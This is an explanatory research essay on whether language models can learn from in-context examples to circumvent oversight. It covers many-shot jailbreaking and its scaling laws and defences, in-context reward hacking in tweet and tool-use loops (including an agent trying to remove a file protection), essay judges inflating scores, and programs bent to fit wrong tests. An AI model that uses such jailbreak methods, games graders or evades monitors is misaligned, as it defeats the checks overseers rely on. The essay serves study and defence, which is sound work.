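# Can language models learn to circumvent oversight from in-context examples alone?

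## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers it uses to make these predictions, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. The predictions also depend on the model's context, which is the instructions, documents, earlier messages and examples that come before. The context window is the amount of this text the model can take into account at once. In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by text in its context, with its weights unchanged.

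People use in-context learning for ordinary purposes, such as showing a model two old invoices so that it formats a third the same way. But a context can also hold examples of successful rule-breaking, or feedback on the model's own failed attempts to satisfy some check. The question is whether a model can learn from these how to get past the checks meant to constrain it. The word "alone" excludes cases where the model learned this through further training or was told to misbehave, since a model that breaks a rule because its user told it to has only followed an instruction.

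### In-context learning

Suppose a context holds the lines "b!r.e/a d = bread" and "r.i!v/e r = river", followed by "g.a/r!d e n =". A capable model will write "garden", because the two examples are enough to show it, without instructions, that it should remove the stray symbols. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) used a task like this to demonstrate in-context learning in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Performance improved with more examples, and it improved faster in larger models. The paper typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as GPT-3's context window could hold. Context windows are now far larger, and when examples are used to overcome a model's trained refusals, the effect of adding more follows a power law well into the hundreds.

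The usual alternative to in-context learning is fine-tuning, in which developers change a model's weights by training it further on thousands of examples or more. That change carries over into every later conversation. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so the old behaviour returns when the examples are removed.

In-context learning generalises differently from fine-tuning, so it is not simply a weaker form of training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave a Google model the same facts through fine-tuning and in context. In one test, the facts were descriptions of fictional celebrities that always gave the name first, and the model had to supply the name from the description. It scored close to zero after fine-tuning but nearly perfectly with the same sentences in its context. The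 advantage of in-context learning was smaller on other datasets, and it almost vanished when the model had to reason about a category from a single fact. By contrast, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning beats in-context learning in most models at picking up the grammar of an artificial language, at least when the test strings come from the same language as the examples. None of this work concerns misconduct, but it does mean that nobody can dismiss a bad example in the context just because it didn't change the weights.

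### Oversight and reward hacking

Oversight means any check on a model's conduct. One such check is a trained refusal, which developers build into the model by training it to decline certain requests. They do this during post-training, the stage after basic text prediction that aims to make a model helpful and safe. Other checks work from outside the model. A classifier sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable, and can block a request before the model reads it or an answer before the user does. A grader scores a piece of work and so decides whether it passes. The grader may be a person, another AI model or a program, such as the tests that check whether code gives the right outputs. A monitor watches for misconduct. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists what can be monitored, including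 a model's internal activations (the signals inside it as it computes), its written reasoning, its actions, and the messages it exchanges with other AI systems. A human reviewer may also read the work, or whatever the monitor flagged, and decide what to do about it.

Developers combine these checks because any one of them can fail, and another may then still prevent the harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call this defence in depth in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report. They report that attackers who had ten tries at prompt injection, meaning inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards, still succeeded about half the time against major models released up to mid-2025.

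The checks also differ in the feedback they give a model. A grader usually returns a verdict, which can stay in the context as feedback for the next attempt. A monitor that never shows its verdicts gives no such feedback, but the model might learn instead from an account of how somebody else got past it.

Reward hacking is earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) defines it similarly for coding agents. (An agent is a model that can take actions, such as editing files and running programs.) As a harmless example, if a teacher wants concise summaries of news articles but an automatic grader gives longer ones more marks, a model that pads its summaries is reward hacking.

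Let *T* be the true value of a piece of work to the person who wanted it, and *S* the score it receives. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference *T* − *S* the proxy gap. On their account, reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts a model towards outputs that raise *S* while lowering *T*. They attribute the gap to compression, since a score reduces many things that people care about to one number, and good work and a convincing imitation can therefore score the same. This holds whether the grader is a person, an AI judge or a program.

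That account is mostly about training, where thousands of small adjustments to the weights push a model towards whatever scores well. This doesn't happen when the weights are fixed, so if a model starts to exploit a grader partway through a conversation, either it already had the tendency or something in the text produced it.

Reward hacking also overlaps only partly with rule-breaking. The padded summary breaks no rule unless the teacher forbade padding, and a model that answers a request it should have declined may have no score to raise. In both cases, a check meant to stop a behaviour fails to stop it.

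### What an example can do

Suppose a model sees examples of padded summaries in its context and then pads its own. The examples may have brought out a behaviour the model already had, taught it a method it lacked (here, that the grader rewards length), or led it to treat padding as allowed. The result is the same padded summary in each case, but the remedies differ. Hiding the method is pointless if the model already knew it, and labelling a bad example as unacceptable will help only if the model padded because it took the examples as permission.

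Research on ordinary tasks has already had to distinguish between examples bringing out an ability the model already has and examples supplying a new one. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned tasks from its examples or recognised tasks it had met in training. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated these possibilities using 16 datasets of classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. In one condition they assigned the labels in the examples at random, so that a glowing review might be labelled "negative". Such examples show what kind of task this is but not how to do it. Models still scored well above chance. With eight examples, even the smallest version of GPT-3 they tested was about 10 percentage points above guessing. This ability to recognise the task hardly improved with larger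 models or more examples. In another condition they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers or letters, applied consistently, so that a model could succeed only by working out the new mapping from the examples. Small models did poorly in this condition, while large ones kept improving as examples were added.

The same reasoning applies to cheating. If garbled or irrelevant examples of a cheat work nearly as well as correct ones, the examples are bringing out behavior the model already had. If only a correct, working example has any effect, the model probably needed to be shown the method. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Pan and colleagues concede that what looks like learning a new mapping could be a sophisticated kind of recognition, in which the model links the pattern to concepts it already had.

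Learning something new from context is harder. *CL-bench* (2026) tests this with 1,899 tasks that a model can solve only by using knowledge supplied in the context. The best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. GPT-5.1 is now well behind the leading models, so the result is better evidence that researchers can measure this ability than of how well current models perform.

The effect of permission is easiest to see in a task that requires no method. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up twelve models as purchasing assistants for an imaginary company. An environmental regulation covered large purchases, and suppliers with the relevant certificate cost nearly twice as much as those without. Choosing the cheaper supplier takes no skill, so a change in compliance cannot be explained by the model learning how to break the rule. When the context mentioned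 that another company had been caught and fined, one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, went from 8% compliance to 92%. News that a peer had escaped an audit reduced compliance, but the effect was weaker and was statistically significant in only two of the twelve models. This is not a pure test of permission, because a story about a fine also changes the penalty a model might expect. It does show that a remark about what happens to others can change a model's behaviour substantially without teaching it any skill.

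*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's capability, what it can do, from its propensity, what it tends to do. Examples that teach a new method add capability, while those that signal permission or bring out an old habit change only propensity. The first test is whether the model can produce the behaviour when asked for it outright, without examples. If it can, the examples did not need to teach it. The second test is to keep an example word for word and change only its label, from "accepted" to "rejected". If the cheating falls, approval was part of the cause; Vaid used such label changes to weigh permission and method as rival explanations for copied cheats. If the cheating persists in a model that could already do it, the examples most likely brought out something already there.

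### Baseline rates and matched controls

These observations mean little without a baseline rate, which is how often the model misbehaves when the examples or feedback are absent. That rate is seldom zero. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model analysed sometimes tried to go outside the defined limits of hacking exercises, although no prompt asked for it. A model that cheats after reading about cheating might also have cheated after reading unrelated text.

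A matched control context is needed as well as a baseline, because examples change several things at once. They lengthen the context, move the rules further from its end, and mention other agents or a grader that the model might otherwise have ignored. The matched control keeps all of these changes and removes only the misconduct. The invented numbers below show why this matters. Each line gives the results of 100 attempts to write a summary under a rule against padding.

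| What the context holds besides the task | Padded summaries out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Four honest summaries, marked accepted | 25 |
| Four padded summaries, marked accepted | 70 |
| The same four padded summaries, marked rejected | 45 |
| No summaries, but a sentence saying that padding is fine | 40 |
| No summaries, but a request to exploit the grader | 90 |

Accepted padded summaries produce a rise of 60 points over an empty context. Honest summaries produce a rise of 15, perhaps because the longer context buries the rule, so the padding and its approval together explain the other 45. Changing the label to "rejected" removes 25 points, which is a fair estimate of what the approval contributed. The remaining 20 come from seeing the padding itself. This imaginary model pads 90 times out of 100 on request, so it already knew how, and those 20 points are better explained by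 an old behaviour coming out than by a new method. If it padded only 10 times out of 100 on request, a new method would be the better explanation.

This problem arises in real experiments. Vaid's coding agents cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, they cheated 33% of the time in the first round, when the file showing teammates' work was still empty, so they had no cheats to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions about how the system accepted work. Without a control for that sentence, an experimenter could easily have mistaken some of its effect for teammates' influence.

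Summerfield and colleagues think much of the research on misbehaving AI has been careless about ruling out simpler explanations, and they compare it to the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Those projects relied on striking anecdotes until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Experimenters can prompt language models in the same way. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a study in which researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, then reported that the models underperformed. The study didn't rule out the explanation that models tend to follow instructions. Similarly, a model given in-context examples may just be continuing a pattern. A matched control can show that the bad content of the examples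 matters, but not that the model has understood anything about oversight.

The content of examples can greatly affect a model's performance even on benign tasks. In *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026), a robot-control model succeeded 26.2% of the time on tasks it had not trained on when given 20 demonstrations of the right task, but only 0.6% of the time when given 20 demonstrations of a different task. The number of demonstrations therefore cannot explain the gap.

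### How far a behaviour carries

Suppose an experiment has a good control and the effect is real. There remains the matter of transfer, the appearance of a behaviour picked up in one setting in a different one. A model that pads one more news summary has done something much less worrying than a model that has moved on to misleading the teacher. Five steps mark out the range:

1. New item. The same behaviour appears on another instance of the same task, such as a padded summary of a different article.
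2. New task. The same trick appears in other work, such as a padded product description.
3. New trick. The model exploits a flaw that no example showed, for instance by stuffing its summary with words that the grader happens to favour.
4. New overseer. The behaviour appears against a different check, so that examples of fooling a grader lead to hiding things from a monitor or a human reviewer.
5. Later session. The behaviour returns after the original context has gone.

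A new item demands little of a model, which may succeed on it, or on a new task, by imitating the examples in front of it. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested 17 models on questions where copying a nearby example gave one answer and applying the rule behind the examples gave another. About a third preferred the copied answer, a few showed no clear preference, and the rest followed the rule. A new trick is harder to explain as imitation because the examples don't show it, but the model may already have known it from training. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) recommends separate tests for choosing a familiar routine, combining familiar rules and inferring an unfamiliar one, while keeping the objects and movements available to the robot the same.

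Whether circumvention carries over to a new overseer matters most for defence in depth, which works well when the layers fail independently. If practice at fooling a grader also made a model more likely to evade a monitor, one failure would make the next more likely, and the combined checks would protect less than their individual reliability suggests.

In-context learning by definition leaves the weights unchanged, so the behaviour can return in a later session only if some text carries it over, such as a file of notes, a shared record of the team's work, or a memory that the agent writes and rereads. The steps therefore do not form a strict order, since a saved note could carry plain copying into next week even if the model never found a new trick. Each step also needs its own baseline and matched control, because a model that often pads product descriptions without the examples does not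 show transfer when it pads another.

Most experiments test trained refusals or graders, probably because it is easy to score whether a model refused or whether its work passed. Few directly test whether models can evade monitors. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) reports that models can learn to avoid a monitor's notice from its earlier verdicts, but the researchers had specially trained those models for the experiment. Control evaluations test whether safeguards would prevent harm even if a model were trying to get around them.

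## Many-shot jailbreaking: hundreds of examples against trained refusals

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request that its post-training taught it to refuse. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that examples alone can do this. They filled a model's context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then added a new harmful request. The model would normally still refuse after a few examples, but it often complied after hundreds.

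The attack worked on the most widely used models of the time, from several developers. It would hardly have been possible a year earlier, when a context window held about as much text as a long essay. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that the company's model Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers more often as the number of examples increased, up to the 256 tested. Larger models often needed fewer examples, perhaps because they tend to be better at in-context learning.

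Claude 2.0 is long out of date. The more lasting result is that the effect grew in a regular pattern with the number of examples, which gave later researchers a way to work out why safety training had done so little to stop it.

### The power law

Counting harmful answers misses the early part of this growth. A model might comply once in 100,000 attempts with no examples and once in 1,000 with ten, yet a test of 100 attempts would probably find no harmful answers in either case. Researchers therefore calculate the probability *p* that the model would produce a particular harmful answer. They report the negative log-likelihood, −ln *p*, which falls as the answer becomes more likely. It is 6.9 when *p* is 0.001 and 0.69 when *p* is 0.5.

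Anil and colleagues found that this quantity follows a power law:

negative log-likelihood = *C* × *n*⁻ᵅ + *K*

Here *n* is the number of examples, *C* sets the level at which the curve starts, α sets how fast it falls as examples are added, and *K* is the floor it approaches. With the invented values *C* = 4, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0, the negative log-likelihood is 4 with one example, 2 with four, 1 with sixteen and 0.5 with sixty-four, so the probability of the harmful answer climbs from about 2% to 61%. When *K* = 0, the curve is a straight line if both axes are logarithmic, and *C* sets its intercept and α its slope.

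Safety training could change either *C* or α, with very different results. If it doubled *C* to 8, the model would need 64 examples to reach the point it used to reach with 16. That is an improvement, but an attacker with a long enough context window could still supply 64 examples. If training instead reduced α to zero, extra examples would have no effect.

The early attempts achieved only the first kind of change. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) summarise the 2024 result as showing that fine-tuning raised the intercept but left the slope unchanged. Panickssery worked on both papers. Anthropic wrote that even fine-tuning a model to refuse requests that looked like many-shot attacks "merely delayed the jailbreak".

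Harmless tasks also produced power-law curves. This suggests that the attack relies on the model's ordinary ability to learn from examples. If so, training that removed the vulnerability might also damage that ability. The similarity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, though, since many processes produce power laws.

### Examples as evidence

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why training might delay the attack without preventing it. They treat in-context learning as an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. On this account, a model has learned many patterns of text, including one in which an assistant refuses harmful requests and one in which it answers them. Before any examples, the second, unsafe pattern has a low probability, called its prior. Each harmful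 example is evidence for this pattern, and the pattern's probability after all the examples is called its posterior.

With just two patterns, the law comes down to this:

odds on the unsafe pattern after *n* examples = (ρ₊ / ρ₋) × *r*ⁿ, where *r* = (*P*₊ / *P*₋)ᵏ

The prior probabilities of the unsafe and safe patterns are ρ₊ and ρ₋. *P*₊ is the probability of an example like those in the context under the unsafe pattern, and *P*₋ is its probability under the safe one. The exponent *k* allows for some examples being more informative than others. Together these give the likelihood ratio *r*, the factor by which each example multiplies the odds. The model's next answer follows a mixture of the two patterns, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

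Suppose *r* is 2, so that each example doubles the odds. The table gives the posterior probability of the unsafe pattern for two priors.

| Harmful examples | Prior of 1 in 1,000 | Prior of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 97% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 97% |

The odds are about even after 10 examples if the prior is one in a thousand, and after 20 if it is one in a million. Training that makes the unsafe pattern a thousand times less likely at the outset therefore means the attack needs only about ten more examples. Such a model would look much safer in a test with a single request, but only a little safer in one with a long context. To stop the attack, training would have to change *r*, either by removing the model's knowledge of the unsafe pattern or by making harmful examples in the context stop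 counting as evidence for it.

The table makes the attack look easier than it is, because it gives the twentieth example as much weight as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that evidence adds up more slowly than this. In their model, the examples' contribution to the logarithm of the odds grows with *n* raised to some power below one. If that power is one half, and a prior of 0.001 still gives even odds after 10 examples, then a prior of one in a million needs twice as much evidence and therefore four times as many examples, 40 instead of 20. Lowering the prior thus delays the change for longer than the table suggests, but doesn't prevent it.

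Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, using yes-or-no questions about whether it would make certain statements. The examples gave answers that fitted an undesirable persona, such as a narcissist. As the number of examples rose to 128, the model's own answers changed slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. The researchers also altered the prior directly by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which lowered or raised the number of examples needed for the change. Their predictions of how many examples it would take for the persona to take over had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed results. Developers might be able to fit such a curve to estimate how many examples a model can withstand. This would be useful because a test that stopped just before the steep part of the curve would make the model look safe. However,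 the published evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion weights choosing between fixed answers, which is very different from a leading model writing a detailed reply.

### Suppressing a behaviour and bringing it back

Nobody can look up the true prior of a commercial model, so Arora and colleagues first trained small models from scratch whose priors they knew. The training data was artificial text drawn equally from five random generators, each with its own statistical patterns. An in-context example was a short run of symbols from one generator. When the researchers fitted their law to the results, it recovered roughly equal priors, which matched the equal shares in the training data.

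They then fine-tuned the models on text from only one generator, treating the other four as unwanted behaviour, and tested whether examples from those four in the context would restore the old behaviour. A modest amount of fine-tuning sharply lowered the prior on the unwanted generators but left the models' knowledge of them mostly intact, and examples could restore the behaviour. With much more fine-tuning, that knowledge deteriorated and suppression became effective. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach that point.

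The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one piece of text over another. This changed more of what the models knew, but it also damaged their knowledge of the favoured generator. So training can do more than lower a prior, at least in a toy model, but doing so may take a lot of training or remove some of the behaviour the developer wanted to keep.

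As a real case, Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's post-training. Post-training had lowered the prior on harmful answers and on three undesirable personas. With enough examples, though, the posterior came close to its maximum in both versions. The researchers suggest that post-training may be too small relative to pretraining to do more than lower the prior.

On seven real models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, the Bayesian law fitted about as well as three rivals with no Bayesian content, including the power law. Its average error was 0.163, and theirs ranged from 0.160 to 0.168. It did better at prediction in the artificial setting. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. Raising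 *C* in the power law multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs, while lowering the prior in the simple Bayesian law adds to that number. Under both laws, a sufficiently long context gets past training of this kind.

### Defences

Later work showed that training can change the slope after all. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some many-shot attacks that end with the assistant behaving properly. They combined this with input sanitisation, in which the company hosting a model removes the markers that make pasted text look like earlier turns of a real conversation.

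With 48 examples in the context, the original model responded acceptably to about 55% of the harmful requests in one test set, and the fine-tuned model to 98%. On another set, where the examples showed an assistant insulting its user, fine-tuning raised the figure from about 4% to 98%. After fine-tuning, adding more examples had no effect or slightly weakened the attack on three of the four sets. On the fourth, more examples still strengthened the attack, and the researchers estimate that it would start working again at around 256 examples, which would need a context window four times as long as the one they used.

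Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where the 2024 work had failed because their training data included attacks adapted to sanitisation. The fine-tuned model could still learn a harmless task from examples, and it refused fewer innocent requests than before. In long everyday conversations, however, AI judges preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20%. The test was limited because the model was small and had a short context window, and sanitisation may have helped partly because the model was too weak to follow the altered format.

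Another option is to give the model more time to reason, without changing its weights. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tried this with o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models that reason in writing before they answer. In one test, the context included many sums with wrong answers, in a passage the model was told to ignore. More examples made the attack more successful, but for any given number of examples, its success fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

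The results for harmful requests were less clear. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests and up to 25% of the time on a reworded set, where extra reasoning did not clearly help. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since it was often debatable whether answering the reworded requests broke any policy. That is plausible, but real requests are often ambiguous too. Extra reasoning also uses more computation on every answer, and it may help the least robust models least, since *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that it adds more robustness to models that are already robust.

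The defence that takes the least compute, like the attack itself, works by adding to the prompt. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests adding one fixed example of a harmful request being refused after the user's request. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, this cut the attack's success rate from 63.5% to 4.2% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 10.2% to 4.5% for GPT-4o. The rate stayed low for the four models tested with up to 256 harmful examples. On Llama, the extra text added about 0.05 seconds per answer, and average scores on ordinary benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 33.6. Two other defences, which retrain the model, took 4.2 and 5.5 hours of training and left success rates of 25% and 28%. The undefended rates are somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives Qwen2.5 7B's as 39.5% at 32 examples in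 one place and 22% in another.

Chen and colleagues propose an explanation for why one refusal can outweigh hundreds of harmful examples. They tracked the model's internal representation of a single harmful request as they put more harmful examples before it. The representation moved step by step from the region typical of harmful requests towards the region typical of harmless ones. They argue that the harmful examples act like temporary harmful fine-tuning, and that the refusal reverses the effect.

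The second half of this argument has a problem because models like Llama process text from left to right. Text placed after a request cannot change how the model has already represented that request, only what it computes next as it begins to answer. Position also mattered a great deal in the experiment. The same refusal left the success rate at 58% at the start of the context and at 42.5% in the middle. A simpler explanation is that the most recent example has the most influence. The defence may work well for that reason, but its success is then poor evidence for the fine-tuning theory.

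Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, found that distance also weakens system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places at the start of the context. They inserted passages from old books between a safety instruction and a jailbreak of a different type. As the passages grew longer, the instruction protected the model less, until it was worse than no instruction at all. Small modifications to the model that act on every piece of text it processes remained protective at all the lengths tested, but they increased refusals of innocent requests by 10 to 18 percentage points.

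Developers can also change or block prompts before they reach the model. In 2024, Anthropic cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case by modifying the prompt. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports a success rate of 0% for 256-example prompts sent to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the company's safety filter rejected them before the model could answer. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model itself would have refused.

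### A strategy or a continued pattern

Many-shot jailbreaking transfers easily to new items, and to new subjects under some conditions. Anil and colleagues found that harmful examples confined to one subject did not make a model comply with requests about another, whereas examples from a mixture of subjects did. This comparison also partly controls for prompt length. Lowet and Kurzeja point out that long stretches of harmless text can weaken a model's safety behaviour by themselves, so length might explain some of the effect of hundreds of examples. But if length explained all of it, the single-subject examples should have worked too.

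These experiments did not test whether the examples made a model better at deceiving a grader or avoiding a monitor. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, the model insulted users whose questions it could properly have answered, but the examples had shown the same behavior, so this was not one kind of misconduct leading to another. As with any in-context learning, the effect lasts only while the examples are in the context.

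Many-shot jailbreaking also probably doesn't teach the model anything about circumvention. The assistant in the examples answers as though there were no check to get round, and only the person who assembled the examples is planning to get round one. Arora and colleagues' comparison suggests that the model could already produce the harmful behaviour and had only become less likely to do so. The same kind of curve appears when the examples teach something unrelated to safety, such as the arbitrary relabelling of financial news that Bigelow and colleagues used to test their theory.

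The reasoning experiments support the same conclusion. Giving o1-mini more time to reason mostly made the attack fail, whereas it should have helped the attack if the examples had taught the model a strategy for defeating its instructions. When the attacker's examples multiplied every correct answer by seven, however, a little reasoning made the attack more successful and a lot of reasoning defeated it. Zaremba and colleagues think the model needed some computation to follow the pattern; with more, it went back to doing the sum it had been asked to do.

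## A writer and a judge in a loop: scores that rise while quality does not

An attacker has to write or collect the examples for a many-shot jailbreak. When a model revises its own work, its earlier attempts and the feedback on them build up in the context without an attacker. That feedback might be a score, a count of likes or an error message, and it is usually an imperfect measure of what people want. This can lead to in-context reward hacking, in which each revision brings the work closer to what earns good feedback and further from what people wanted, without any training.

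Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt described in-context reward hacking in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). They distinguished two ways a model can respond to feedback. In output refinement, it rewrites text, such as a tweet, after seeing how much engagement the last version got. In policy refinement, it changes its plan of action, for instance after a software tool returns an error. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *LCO* that the tweets GPT-4 optimised for engagement became more toxic, and that an agent running on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to complete its task.

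### Tweets and error messages

Wan and colleagues reran both kinds of experiment while testing a defence. On their definition, in-context reward hacking has occurred by step *t* of a run if

*H*ₜ > *H*₁ and *F*ₜ < *F*₁

where *H* is a person's rating of how helpful the run has been so far and *F* is a rating of how safe it has been. The model does not have to be trying to exploit anything. The table gives their results for models without the defence.

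| Model | Runs in which tweets tended to grow more toxic | Tool-use runs with unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68.8% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.0% | 33.1% |

If toxicity went up and down at random, about half the runs would show an upward trend, so the figure for GPT-3.5 is barely above chance. A test of its overall trend nevertheless found it statistically significant. The other three figures are harder to attribute to chance. However, GPT-3.5 rated how engaging the tweets were, rather than a real audience. In a variant with several competing agents, each saw the most engaging tweet of the previous round. Toxicity tended to rise in 69% of GPT-4's runs in this variant, so competition did not add to the effect.

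The tool-use runs took place in a simulated environment, and GPT-4 judged what was unsafe. In one illustration, an agent clearing a list of tasks finds that one is protected and tries to remove the protection so it can delete the task. This is closer to circumventing oversight than writing a rude tweet is, because the protection was there to prevent deletion.

It is less clear that error messages cause such behaviour. GPT-3.5 behaved unsafely in 10% of runs when the tools never failed, 14% when they could fail once and 32% when they could fail twice, but only 8% when they could fail three times. Wan and colleagues suggest that the agent gives up after too many errors. GPT-4's rate was also 10% without errors, but it fell to between 4% and 8% with them, because the model tended to stop when it could not finish the task safely. Judging by the percentages, there were probably about 50 runs per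 setting, so the rise from 10% to 32% would be about eleven extra runs.

### The essay experiment

The more toxic tweets may still have been more engaging, so the tweet experiment shows a harmful side effect, not a failure at the task itself. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether scores could rise without an improvement in the quality they were meant to measure.

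The experiment started with 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of a model acted as judge, giving each essay written feedback and scores from 1 to 10. A second copy acted as writer and revised the essay in response. The researchers repeated this five times. Both copies had a rubric covering grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. The researchers also varied whether each copy could see one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 series of essays for each model.

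To find out whether the essays were really improving, the researchers hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to mark them using the same rubric. Three people marked each essay, and none of them saw two versions from the same series, so they couldn't give a later draft credit just because it looked like a response to criticism. The researchers also used a fresh judge, the same model with the same rubric but without the earlier conversation.

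With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human markers gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the revised essays much higher than the humans did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The two agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation, which kept improving. The human scores for everything else levelled off after one revision or eventually declined.

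The fresh judge's scores stayed close to the human ones, which rules out the simplest explanation, that GPT-3.5 is just a bad judge of essays. The result also fits poorly with an explanation that Jane Pan and colleagues propose, in which writer and judge share blind spots because they are the same model, so the revisions drift towards an essay that wrongly impresses both. Such an essay should have impressed the fresh judge too. The blind spot might appear only when the judge can see the conversation, but then the conversation would be misleading the judge, rather than the essay alone.

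The effect of shared context supports this. The gap between judge and human scores was clear when writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When one saw three and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The total amount of context cannot explain this, since the mismatched pairs had more of it than the pairs that saw one round each. With only 23 essays per combination, though, a smaller gap could have gone undetected. A simple remedy is to have the final draft marked by a judge without the earlier drafts in its context.

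The marks could be only loosely tied to the text, as one series from the paper shows. The original essay was about leading a school choral speaking team. GPT-3.5's first revision mostly reworded phrases, yet the mark for detail rose from 5 to 8. In a later round, the writer returned the essay unchanged, and the detail mark fell from 9 to 7. Individual marks were evidently noisy, so the evidence for inflation comes from the averages.

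The gap was smaller with GPT-4. The GPT-4 judge still gave higher scores than the human markers, but the human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. Jane Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less susceptible. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and in Wan and colleagues' tweet experiment GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5. The results may be compatible, since a stronger writer could satisfy a rubric better while also causing more of the harm that the rubric leaves out.

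### Programs bent to fit wrong tests

Unlike an essay, whose quality is partly a matter of taste, a program can be plainly right or wrong. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this to test what models do when the feedback is wrong. They took 184 programming problems, each with a few tests that supplied feedback and a larger hidden set that determined whether a program was correct. For each problem, they swapped the expected answers of two feedback tests, so that both were wrong. The model had eight chances to revise its program, each time after seeing one test that the program had failed.

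GPT-5's first program was correct 82.4% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 71.4% after one round of feedback, then fluctuated and ended at 78.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68.9% to 60.5% after one round and 51.2% after eight, although it improved steadily when all the tests were correct. Both models are now some way behind the best models.

A correct program can fail only incorrect tests, so any failure its writer sees is false feedback. The drop in the first round therefore means that at least 13% of GPT-5's correct programs and 12% of Claude's became incorrect after a single piece of false feedback. The true shares may be higher, because some incorrect programs may have become correct in the same round, which would offset part of the loss.

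Chen and colleagues also counted the revisions that fitted a program to a wrong test. A revision counted if the program had failed the wrong test before the model saw that test, then passed it afterwards along with all the correct feedback tests. Each model made at least one such revision in about 10% of its runs. GPT-5's cases came from 30 problems and Claude's from 57. GPT-5 often reversed the change in the next round, whereas Claude more often added further errors.

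The researchers used GPT-5 to sort these revisions into types, and its labels matched their own in 47 of 50 cases. For most models, the most common type, making up 40% to 70% of revisions, was a program that solved a different problem from the one set. The model seems to have treated its first reading of the question as mistaken. Crude special cases, which return the wrong answer for one particular input, were rarer. A human reviewer would spot these more easily than a plausible solution to the wrong problem.

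COBALT is a method for training models to improve programs over several rounds. Training rewarded programs for passing correct tests, but it made two small models more susceptible to wrong ones. R1-Distill 8B made 61 revisions that fitted a wrong test before this training and 196 after it. For Qwen3 8B, the count rose from 229 to 855. Greater skill may explain part of this, since only programs that passed all the correct feedback tests could count. But it is unlikely to explain the nearly fourfold increase for Qwen3, whose first programs were correct 47% of the time after training, up from 39% before. Because the feedback in training was always reliable, the models had little reason to learn to doubt it.

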